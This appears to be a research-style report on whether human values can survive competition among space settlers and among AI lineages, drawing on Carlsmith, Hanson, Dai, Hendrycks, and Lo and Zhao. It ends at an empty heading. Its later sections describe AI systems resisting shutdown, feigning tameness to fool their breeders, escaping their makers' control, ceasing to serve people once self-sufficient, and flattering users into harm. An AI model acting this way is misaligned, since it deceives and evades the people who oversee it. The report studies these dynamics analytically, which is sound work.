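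But a civilisation doesn't need to be certain of its safety before it spends resources on anything besides defence. Omohundro's resource balance principle limits how much it would put into defence. If a tenth of its resources provided nearly all the safety available, it could use the other nine tenths for things like music and friendship, even with some danger left. Waiting for certainty would also waste energy, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light.

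The danger may also be small. Carlsmith suspects that no other civilisation is close enough to meet, since the simplest explanation for why we have seen no sign of one is that life is very rare and the universe very big. He concedes that a civilisation that had held itself back would probably lose to a fully grown, power-seeking one. A commenter on his talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with few resources, and estimated that leaving pure expanders unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. By the break-even rule, even a 20% loss would justify dropping human values only if the overlap were above 80%.

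### Successors with other values

An objection from 2022 applies even if there are no aliens. The late switch requires every generation of machines to pass the same final values to the next. An agent that wants successors with its own values has to check each new design, while an agent that will accept any powerful successor can skip the check. Carlsmith lists skipping it among the possible advantages of agents with few scruples. Some countries founded colonies that broke away and became very influential, so those countries had a large effect on the world through successors they no longer controlled. A devout man who avoids new ideas for fear of losing his faith may also miss knowledge that would have made him more powerful.

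The productivity lost to checking new designs can compound. Suppose each new design makes a civilisation 10% more productive. Careless builders produce one every 10 years, and careful builders take five weeks longer, or 10.1 years. After 10,000 years the careful builders are about ten designs behind, which makes their rivals 2.6 times as productive. The careful builders catch up only if there is a best possible design, because their rivals can't improve further once they reach it.

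The writer who raised the objection argues that competition should favour a middle degree of faithfulness rather than complete carelessness, because an agent whose successors resemble it will have more descendants like itself. That degree is probably lower where settlers are entering new territory or trying new kinds of mind. The writer gives at least a 30% chance that competition will shape values indefinitely, and guesses that the resulting future would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled. If that is right, the late switch fails, because a middle degree of faithfulness is not enough to preserve one set of values through billions of years of redesign. The writer instead proposes building successors whose lives would be worth something in themselves, much as parents hope their children will flourish without expecting them to obey forever.

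### Values that cannot wait

Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, calls the late-switch argument the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". He accepts that it narrows the gap between some values, because someone who wants more happy people can create them later. But in a follow-up he argues that preventing suffering is different, because the switch comes too late to prevent suffering that occurs during the expansion.

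He compares agents who value pleasure and also want to avoid suffering with agents who value only pleasure. Suppose that expanding at full speed creates *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. The first group subtracts *x*/10 from each unit it gains and will slow down to reduce this loss, while the second group ignores the suffering. The suffering might come from wars with other settlers, or from software that runs the probes and can feel pain. The first group also has more to fear from a mistake in copying its values, since agents with a slightly corrupted wish for happy minds could fill a galaxy with miserable ones.

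Someone also suggested to Shulman that probes might suffer, with each one that ran out of energy experiencing something like starvation. Shulman answered that a probe carries mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computation, so any misery on the journey would be small compared with the happiness created afterwards. That answer is reasonable for someone willing to weigh the misery against the happiness, but someone who thinks no amount of later happiness can justify torture on the way would have to expand more slowly or stay at home.

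How much such scruples matter depends partly on technology. One of Buhler's readers compares technical progress to climbing a mountain. If several paths lead to the top, a civilisation that refuses to take a cruel one can use another. If the only path requires software that suffers, the civilisations that reach the top will be those willing to use it, with or without misgivings.

The same reasoning applies to other values about conduct. An agent that promises not to lie or steal has to keep that promise throughout the ten billion years of expansion, not just at the end. People's present enjoyments are less of a problem, since 800 gigawatts would feed everyone on Earth while the probes travelled. So a late switch can preserve much of what people value, but honesty and concern for others, which the surveys place under the highest-rated type of value, would restrict how the expansion could proceed.

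Unless a civilisation fixes its values early, Buhler also expects selection to be much stronger within it than between civilisations, because there is more variety to select from. One reader thought both effects were fairly weak. To this reader, the people now trying hardest to control advanced AI seemed more grasping than average, but not drastically so.

### Copying values for a billion years

Whether a civilisation can keep its values from changing depends partly on whether it can store them. Lukas Finnveden, with Jess Riedel and Shulman, has argued that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The values could be stored as whole minds, which later generations would consult about unforeseen cases.

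A reader asked how many copies this would take. The answer used the error rate of ordinary computer memory, where each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. The computer stores each bit several times and resets every copy to match the majority once a day.

| Copies of each bit | Condition of one petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only about a 0.4% chance of being intact |
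| 3 | About a million errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Keeping five complete sets in different places would protect against accidents and bring the total to 25 times the original data. A civilisation that stored all its data this way would use 96% of its storage for spares and would probably fall behind its rivals, but only a few crucial files need such care. If the instruction about welfare makes up a billionth of a probe's data, 25 copies of it make up 25 billionths.

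Keeping a record of values intact is much easier than keeping a civilisation faithful to it. Finnveden suggests starting up fresh copies of the original minds for important decisions, since they have had no time to drift, and taking majority votes among AI systems with different experiences. But his strongest claims are about an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, and a civilisation competing with rivals has less time to hold votes.

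One reader described how such a system could still fail. In the example, a civilisation is committed to maximising pleasure, and an AI finds a persuasive argument that a new kind of mind feels twice as much pleasure for the same resources. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that every AI there shares, and the new minds feel something other than pleasure. The stored values are intact, and the civilisation believes it is obeying them. Forbidding philosophy could prevent this mistake, but the civilisation could then never correct errors it had made at the start. The reader added that calling lock-in feasible means little without saying how much value it would lose, since a method might work and still lose 99% of what the future could have been worth.

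Tomasik doubts that a civilisation's goals will stay neatly stored in one place. A human brain has no such place, only many impulses whose strength rises and falls. A future civilisation may likewise be made up of interacting parts, with goals that emerge from the whole and change as its membership changes. Machines can also edit their goals more easily than people can, so values might drift faster.

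Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a self-improving AI that can't prove its changes are safe has some independent chance of failing with each change, and is practically certain to fail over a billion changes. If each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting the AI's values, the values have a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and essentially no chance of surviving a billion. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion, the risk per change would have to be about one in ten billion. Tomasik suspects that the systems that learn most freely will be the hardest to prove anything about, and that competition will push their builders to hurry.

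He does see one reason for hope. He compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls about long enough may drop in and stay there unless something knocks it out, but by then it may have rolled a long way. Today's values are the latest of very many in the history of life, and he would be surprised if they were the ones that lasted.

Even so, a plan that will probably fail can be better than giving up human values at the start. Suppose the late switch succeeds with probability *q*, and that a civilisation that loses its values on the way becomes a pure expander, whose future is worth the overlap *v*. Leaving carrying costs aside, the plan is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*v*, which is more than *v* whenever *q* is above 0 and *v* is below 1. With *q* at 10% and *v* at 50%, the plan is worth 0.55 instead of 0.50, so a civilisation should accept a relative reduction of up to about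 9% in its chance of survival to try it. But if its values decay into something like Buhler's corrupted wish for happy minds, and that future is worth −0.1, the plan is worth only 0.01, and becoming a pure expander at the start would have been better.

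## Models of rivalry: when restrained settlers lose to unrestrained ones

A civilisation that plans a late switch has to keep up with its rivals until then. Shulman's Eudaimonians did this by copying the Locusts while carrying one extra file. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano generalised this idea. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with other values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence", which the group can later use for whatever it likes. For example, if a paperclip maximiser builds factories and an army, people who want concert halls can also build factories and an army.

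The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal", or copy, that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure way to win.

Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that they could tell an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the details to it. Dai thought this required an AI that planned far better than its users yet stayed under their control, and he did not think Christiano had explained how it would do both. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with other values because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

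### When copying is safe

Some of the support for the assumption comes from a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games the players' shares always add up to 1, and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose 20 of 100 players have found a clever strategy. The other 80 can split into four groups of 20, each independently playing the same strategy. By symmetry, all five groups expect the same share, so the 80 can expect four fifths of the total.

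Small groups get no such protection. In a game where everyone names a number from 1 to 100 and those who name the most popular number divide the prize, a majority can secretly agree on a random number. An outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it, so outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize. Copying therefore protects human values only while people or machines that hold those values have most of the power. Real rivals also start from different positions, which can make copying impossible, as when a landlocked country faces a rival with a naval strategy.

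The theorem also requires a fixed total, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Dai invented a small game to show what can happen when the total isn't fixed. Player A might be a humane civilisation that would rather its rival inherited the universe than nobody did.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If A passes, B has the same choices, with the 60% now in B's favour. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

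B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. For A, passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A had the same button as B and the first chance to use it, but pressing it, as B would, was the worse choice by A's own standards. If A had not cared about B's future, it would have pressed and won 60% of the time.

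One AI safety researcher replied that people who care about the long run care mostly about long-run resources, and that the total is nearly fixed, with a few exceptions. Whether the total is nearly fixed in space depends on how much the settlers use up getting there.

### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) makes the standard argument that settlers would use up a great deal of resources. In its model, settlers travel as "seeds" that land at "oases", such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. At each oasis they choose how long to stay, how many seeds to send, how fast and tough to make them, and how far they can fly. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

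Hanson then asks which settlers will be at the front after a very long time. Suppose each oasis launches 1,000 seeds and two of them survive to settle somewhere new. Settlers who left a little earlier, with only 500 seeds, would still have one survivor, and it would be ahead of everyone else. Settlers can trade any surplus for speed in this way, so at a stable leading edge an average of exactly one seed per oasis survives. Enormous growth at each stop only makes up for enormous losses between stops. Toughness becomes extremely valuable because, if the danger per mile is constant, a million seeds that are twice as tough do as well as a trillion plain ones.

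Settlers at the front eventually care mainly about staying there, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". They use whatever supports rapid growth, perhaps asteroids with useful metals and good sunlight, and leave resources that may take too long to exploit, such as the bulk of a star. Settlers who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front instead of building anything that lasts.

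This doesn't make the settlers in Hanson's model reckless. They generally launch only after growth at home has begun to slow, and they have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. As Christiano argued, selection at the frontier favors patience, but here it favors the kind that helps settlers expand faster.

In the model, the late switch has a problem that Shulman's estimate left out. If keeping up means using the best resources at every stop, a probe that plans to build concert halls has to use up those resources as its rivals do and build with what remains. That might still be a great deal, since most of the matter in a solar system is in its star. Hanson says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that it neglects slower settlers with different preferences. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached about half as much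 space, and it might do quite well if it could live on the resources the first wave left behind.

### A contest for one galaxy

Dai later reduced the race to two players and two galaxies. Each player owns half of the first galaxy. They compete for the second, which is worth 1, by using up some of what they own, and each wins a share in proportion to its spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends with

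(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A's best reply to *b* is √*b* − *b*. When both players reply this way, each spends 0.25 of a galaxy, wins half of the new galaxy and ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. Together they use up half a galaxy, a quarter of the two they had access to at the start.

They would both prefer to spend less. If each spent 0.01, each would end with 0.99. But then either could raise its spending to 0.09, take 90% of the new galaxy and end with 1.31, leaving the other with 0.59.

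Both of Dai's players want to keep what they have. This report extends the model, with its own calculations, by replacing one of them with a pure expander that cares only about the new galaxy. The expander spends its whole 0.5 because it has no other use for it. The other player's best reply is to spend about 0.207. The expander takes 71% of the new galaxy and controls about 55% of all remaining resources, while its opponent ends with 0.59 instead of the 0.75 it would have had against an ordinary rival.

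If the contest moves on to a third and a fourth galaxy, and each player looks only one galaxy ahead, the results are as follows.

| New galaxies contested | Expander's share of the latest | Expander's total holdings | Opponent's total holdings | Opponent's holdings against an ordinary rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.25 |

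The expander soon takes nearly all of each new galaxy, but it never owns more than one at a time, because it uses up each galaxy to reach the next. This resembles Hanson's leading edge. The expander's opponent keeps a modest home and is shut out of almost everything else. The model assumes that the expander can't attack even that home.

This result depends heavily on the rule that shares are proportional to the resources burned. Under that rule, a player that burns ten times as much as its rival wins 91% of the new galaxy, however much the two burn in total. If burning ten times as much won only 56%, two ordinary players would burn just 0.025 each, and burning everything would be a poor way to gain power. A pure expander that burned its entire 0.5 would win 57% of the new galaxy but control only 39% of all remaining resources, because its opponent would keep nearly all of its old holdings.

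Physics gives some reason to think returns to spending diminish. A critic of Dai's argument believed that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources could launch a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed. Over 1,000 light years, raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves nine years. Raising it to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves 11 months. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being worthwhile, but thought settlers could gain by sending more ships, including warships. He also suggested that if probes can cross only a limited distance at a time, each newly settled galaxy will put new targets within reach for settlers to fight over. Nobody in the exchange had worked out the physics in detail, so the figure of a quarter is better read as an illustration of how waste arises than as an estimate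 of its size.

### What coordination can't fix

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates two problems that Dai's contest combines. In one, two ordinary players burn half a galaxy, but both regret it and would sign an enforceable agreement to stop. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

An agreement is much harder to reach with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want only to expand. A paperclip maximiser is reluctant to burn resources because it wants to turn them into paperclips later, but a locust may be happy to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It also enjoys arms races, so its neighbours can't offer to end one for mutual benefit. Carlsmith lists several other ways that copying a rival's strategy might fail.

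| What the restrained side cares about | What a rival can do instead |
|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Lie, cheat and steal |
| Harm done along the way | Use suffering, exploitation or tyranny if they are productive |
| Fragile things, such as human bodies | Fight without having to guard them |
| What its successors value | Build any successor that is powerful |
| Honest persuasion | Spread values that are easier to sell |
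| Careful reflection | Act first, even if it would later regret the action |

The list is weaker evidence against human values than it looks, because Carlsmith picks whichever rival would have the advantage in each case, which he admits is cheating a little. A bad agent may also have rules it won't break or fragile things to protect. He also doesn't think agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Human values would lose badly only if a rival with the right advantage appeared in a setting where that advantage matters.

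A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money, and that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could trade very efficiently in a world with no conscious beings. He is similarly cautious about the success of free societies, because their track record covers only about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

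The usual answer to a rival that no deal will satisfy is to stop it from arising or growing. That might mean banning the creation of pure expanders, or limiting settlement, reproduction, weapons and even technical progress. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforces the limits could become a tyrant, or merely be incompetent and keep out better ideas, as guilds and monopolies have done. Controllers with too much power may erode what people value, just as competition may when there is too little control.

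Another questioner proposed forbidding only pure expanders and letting everyone else live as they like. This would be a much lighter form of control, and Carlsmith agrees that it would help if only a narrow group of values were dangerous. But he expects pressure towards expansion across the whole range of values. An agent that values growth for its own sake slightly more than its neighbours do may do slightly better than them, and it isn't clear where a law would draw the line. He concludes that the best futures probably require considerable constraint on competition, at least from expanders, despite the risks.

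### Defence and bargaining

Several people think this exaggerates the danger because defence in space would be easier than attack. A writer on space governance guesses that a star system could hold off an equally large attacker with about a fifth of its energy. The attacker has to send its weapons across light years, aim at a target it can see only as it was years ago, and wait years more to learn whether the weapons hit. The defender can make repairs during that time. Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people make such claims about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

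If they are right, the humane player in the galaxy contest can safely keep its 0.62. But easy defence doesn't help that player win the next galaxy, and it makes the race more important, because whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it for good. Defence protects human values best once the settling is over, or where no expander has a head start.

Bargaining may also work better than Carlsmith's description suggests, depending on what the expander wants. The expander in the extended contest values territory and burns its old holdings only to get more. If neither side spends anything, any deal that gives the expander between 71% and 91% of the new galaxy leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. An expander that enjoys the burning itself would refuse, and the deal would need some way to stop any expander from accepting it and then spending its 0.5 anyway.

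Bargaining can save the resources that a war would destroy, but it still favours the side that is readier to fight. Two ordinary players would divide the new galaxy equally, whereas the expander gets at least 71%. In Dai's game with the button, too, nobody wastes anything, but the humane side gives up. An agent with very few resources might gain similar power over everyone else if it could threaten to destroy everything, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light.

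### Rivals from elsewhere

All of these rivals could come from Earth, whereas Tyler worried about aliens. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies to both kinds of rival. Buhler claims that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations that hold the most territory will tend to have those values. He calls this trivially true but is unsure how large the effect is.

In his main example, some people in a civilisation simply want to expand, and others want to expand only if it is safe. If they form separate groups, the first group expands faster. If the cautious people join the others' project to make it safer, they slow it down and gradually lose their places in it, until only those who don't press for safety remain. He expects advanced AI to speed this up. One reader answered that a way to travel at nearly the speed of light using few resources, perhaps with small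 black holes, would let mildly expansionist civilisations spread about as fast as fanatical ones. Another noted that if AI often escapes its makers' control, many of the agents in space will have values closer to random than to those selection favoured.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when we might meet such civilisations. It assumes that advanced life requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so we would expect most civilisations to appear far in the future, which makes humans seem strangely early.

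Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change what they take, will soon fill the universe. Any civilisation that finds it empty must therefore appear early. The researchers use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, and the present date to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. They infer the expansion speed from the empty sky, because we would probably see some of these civilisations if they expanded slowly, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

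Each part of this reasoning has critics. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the shared history of life and the Earth's surface to argue that something like humans may have been a more predictable outcome than the hard-steps model implies. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) finds that complex life on Earth may last longer than people thought, which suggests fewer hard steps. Hanson and colleagues' formula gives about four steps if 1.1 billion years remain, as they assumed, and between two and three if 1.8 billion remain. Even with fewer steps, humans still look early unless planets around long-lived stars are also poor places for life.

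Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* identifies a hidden premise, the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of our kind. Philosophers disagree about whether this or some other way of reasoning from our own existence is right. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be easy to see. If it isn't, an empty sky is much weaker evidence about who is out there and how fast they travel.

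Even if the estimate is right, it provides little support for the fear that human values would be fatal. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens when two civilisations meet, which could be a fight or a peaceful border. If the border holds, its position depends mostly on who started first. Suppose two civilisations begin a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. (These figures are again this report's own.) A head start of 100 million years moves the border by 25 million light years. If human values made one civilisation 1% slower, the border would move by only about 2.5 million light years. A civilisation 1% slower than its neighbours, with one at that distance on every side, would lose about 1.5% of its volume, so by the break-even rule it should drop its values only if the overlap were above 98.5%.

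If the border doesn't hold, a side that is only slightly weaker could lose everything. Whether to fear aliens therefore depends on how wars between galaxies would go, and there is no evidence about that. Any meeting with aliens is also at least 200 million years away, while competition among our descendants could begin as soon as some of them start to settle space.

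## Evolutionary models: when selection rewards AI that serves people

Companies and armies already compete to build the best AI systems, and they copy the designs that do well. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Suppose one company forbids its AI to break the law, while a rival only tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it tends to do better, and other firms adopt it. Systems that resist being switched off also last longer. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass within a human lifetime, and the original builders' intentions would soon stop mattering.

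In effect, Hendrycks claimed that concern for people continually uses up some of an AI's resources, and that competition will eliminate any AI that has it. But using resources this way can also help a competitor survive. For example, a shop that buys fire insurance earns less than its uninsured neighbour in every year without a fire, but a fire could put the neighbour out of business.

### Helpfulness as insurance

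*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Its AI population consists of lineages, which are groups of copies with a common design, such as one company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, an "aligned" copy gives up some of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public-health work, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of its resources to make more copies of itself. Each lineage passes on a fixed tendency to do one or the other. Lineages that leave more copies become more common, whether or not the copies understand or care about human welfare.

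The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao show that dependence alone is not enough. Suppose a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in the next generation and an aligned one leaves 1.8. The aligned copies' work makes people richer, and people build more data centres, so every copy leaves 10% more. The figures rise to 2.2 and 1.98, but the self-directed copies keep the same proportional advantage, because the benefit goes to every lineage and not only to the one that produced it.

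In the model, the reward that goes specifically to helpful copies is human help after a disaster. Copies in one lineage often rely on the same trained model, data centres and power supply, so a single fault can stop them all. (Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematics problem in September 2026.) After such a fault, people choose which copies to restore. If they prefer copies that have served them, a lineage that gave up some growth in ordinary times to serve people loses much less in the disaster.

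An example with numbers invented for this report shows why this can be enough. In the 90% of periods when nothing goes wrong, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.8. In the other 10%, when a shared failure occurs, a self-directed copy leaves only 0.1 on average and an aligned one leaves 1.0. The self-directed copies have the higher simple average, 1.81 per period against 1.72. But growth multiplies from one period to the next, so one very bad period can undo many good ones. Over ten periods with one failure, a single self-directed copy becomes 2⁹ × 0.1, or about 51 copies, while an aligned one becomes 1.8⁹ × 1.0, or about 198. Long-run growth is highest when 90% of a lineage's activity is aligned, which gives about 199 copies over the same ten periods.

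If people are less selective and restore self-directed copies too, the advantage soon disappears.

| What a self-directed copy leaves after a failure | Best share of aligned activity | Ten periods, all self-directed | Ten periods, all aligned | Ten periods, best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 51 | 198 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 256 | 198 | 257 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 307 | 198 | 307 |

Self-directed copies that leave 0.6 in a failure still do much worse than aligned copies, which leave 1.0. But the gap is no longer large enough to make up for the aligned copies' lower growth in all other periods.

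A mixture is possible only if copies in the same lineage act independently. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose copies all act the same way in each generation, and find that selection then favours complete alignment or none. In the example, the best share would be 100% instead of 90% in the first row, and 0% in the other two rows. This second case may be more realistic because copies of an AI model start out identical, although their behaviour can diverge as they interact with different users.

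### How selective and how necessary people must be

Lo and Zhao derive a formula for the aligned share that selection favours when people provide restoration and nothing else:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *R*) / (2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in one generation, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. Accuracy, *s*, is the chance that people restore an aligned copy; they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. *R* is the lineage's ability to restore its own copies relative to people's ability to restore them. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The rest is protection that a selfish copy gets anyway, because people restore it by mistake or because its lineage can repair itself.

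Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people are always right and the AI can't repair itself, selection favours an aligned share of 20%. If people are right 90% of the time, the share falls to about 8%, and if they are right less than about 85.5% of the time, it falls to zero. Even if people are always right, the share reaches zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. So an AI could rely on humans for most of its repairs and still have no evolutionary reason to help them.

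These demanding conditions apply only when people offer nothing except repairs. If people also reward aligned copies in ordinary times, and the extra reward makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours complete alignment even if failures are rare. In the example with 2 and 1.8 copies, people would have to give each aligned copy enough to leave 2 copies, and give self-directed copies nothing. This is closer to how companies sell AI now, since customers pay for the service while they use it.

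### Losing the incentive

An AI lineage can also stop needing its human insurers if it puts resources into its own backups, and Lo and Zhao find that this change would be sudden. In one of their examples, people are right 95% of the time, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, and each unit of resources devoted to service brings nine units of restoration. The lineage puts nothing into its own backups while they provide less than nine units of restoration per unit of resources, and it stops serving people altogether once they provide more.

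Growth in the number of copies can have the same result without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers must look after more copies, each copy can expect less help. Suppose a lineage can restore itself 5% as well as people can. When its population has quadrupled, each copy gets a quarter as much human help, so the lineage can restore itself 20% as well as people can, and its incentive to help people has almost gone. Lo and Zhao prove that this process eventually ends alignment permanently if self-directed copies can keep multiplying without human help.

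People may also stop being selective. Checking which systems have really been helpful takes time and money, yet someone who never checks still benefits from the better hospitals. In the model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check have fewer descendants and die out. If those who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but usually only if enough people already do it, because a few careful people can't make helpfulness worthwhile for an AI.

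I doubt that inherited habits will decide this, because AI is changing much faster than human families are. Governments could tax everyone to pay for inspectors, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result. But the temptation to let others do the checking doesn't depend on inheritance. A firm that tests its AI suppliers extensively also spends more than a competitor that relies on the firm's published results.

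### Enough help to survive

Selection may favour some alignment but not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of all activity must be aligned. Selection could produce an aligned share of 20% and people would still go extinct, provided the AI population could outgrow the human one without help.

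If the AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer copies of the AI, so further failures shrink the AI population until people can recover.

The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population can provide more restoration, which makes serving people more worthwhile. Two runs began with identical conditions. In one, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth, so humans had time to multiply and the aligned share rose to a safe level. In the other, there was only one early failure, so the AI population grew quickly and the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000 runs, the aligned share reached the safe level within ten human generations 52% of the time.

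Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. When people also gave a reward worth 20% of a copy's ordinary output, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they are not the odds of survival. But the size of the increase suggests that rewarding help matters more than rescuing helpful copies after a disaster.

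Lo and Zhao also find that direct human control over which systems may multiply can encourage helpfulness, but does not guarantee that the helpfulness is genuine or will last.

Selection in this model can be very slow. In the ten-period example, complete alignment did almost as well as the best mixture, and a small advantage takes a long time to change a population. When Lo and Zhao started simulations with mostly aligned populations, the median time to get close to the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Engineers would deliberately redesign these systems many times in that period.

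### Tame animals and useful tools

The best-known reply to Hendrycks is based on this kind of deliberate choice. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems meet the usual minimum conditions for natural selection, because the systems vary, pass on their features, and include some designs that spread more than others. But dogs bred by humans meet these conditions as fully as wolves do. Wolves have to look after themselves, whereas people are likely to kill a dog that attacks them or keep it from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient.

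Boudry and Friederich argue that what selection favours in AI depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. As long as people make such decisions, AI is domesticated, and selection will favour whatever traits its breeders want. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI systems that kill most efficiently. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

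Hendrycks could answer that companies under pressure will breed AI carelessly. Boudry (2025), summarizing the argument in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Nuclear power also became safer as the public demanded it. These cases are encouraging, but a plane crash is obvious to everyone. A customer may have much more trouble telling whether an AI system has served her well or only appeared to, which is the problem of accuracy in Lo and Zhao's model.

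A selfish AI might also recognise what its breeders want and pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what needs explaining. For natural selection to produce selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside. In that argument, a chess robot can work out that it should stay plugged in without having evolved to be selfish.

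In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects both arguments, at least for AI systems built on language models trained on human text. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, so natural selection gave them drives to survive, gather resources and compete. A language model does nothing to maintain itself. Staff at the data centre keep the power on, users supply the goals, and developers keep whichever designs users find most useful. Heylighen concludes that such a system has no reason to dominate anyone and will be, if anything, too eager to please.

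He answers Omohundro by arguing that no real agent can work out the best way to maximise a single goal. Even in chess, there are more possible games than particles in the universe, so a player can't examine them all. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, and they have learned from human writing what people find plausible and acceptable. A model designing a paperclip factory won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training text would lead it to do so.

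This makes the most extreme paperclip stories less convincing, but I don't think it removes the ordinary reasons for self-preservation. A person can see that she needs money and a working phone without listing every possible future. Human writing is also full of people who protect themselves and gain influence, so such steps will often seem plausible. Laboratory tests can examine whether AI agents take them.

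Heylighen recognises that eagerness to please is itself a problem. Some people have become more deluded, or have even killed themselves, after chatbots agreed with and encouraged their worst ideas. Selection by users rewards this behaviour. An AI industry could be thoroughly domesticated and still produce only part of what people value, because what users choose in the moment is not always good for them, and people who pay nothing have little influence over which AIs are selected.

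### Facts that would decide between the two pictures

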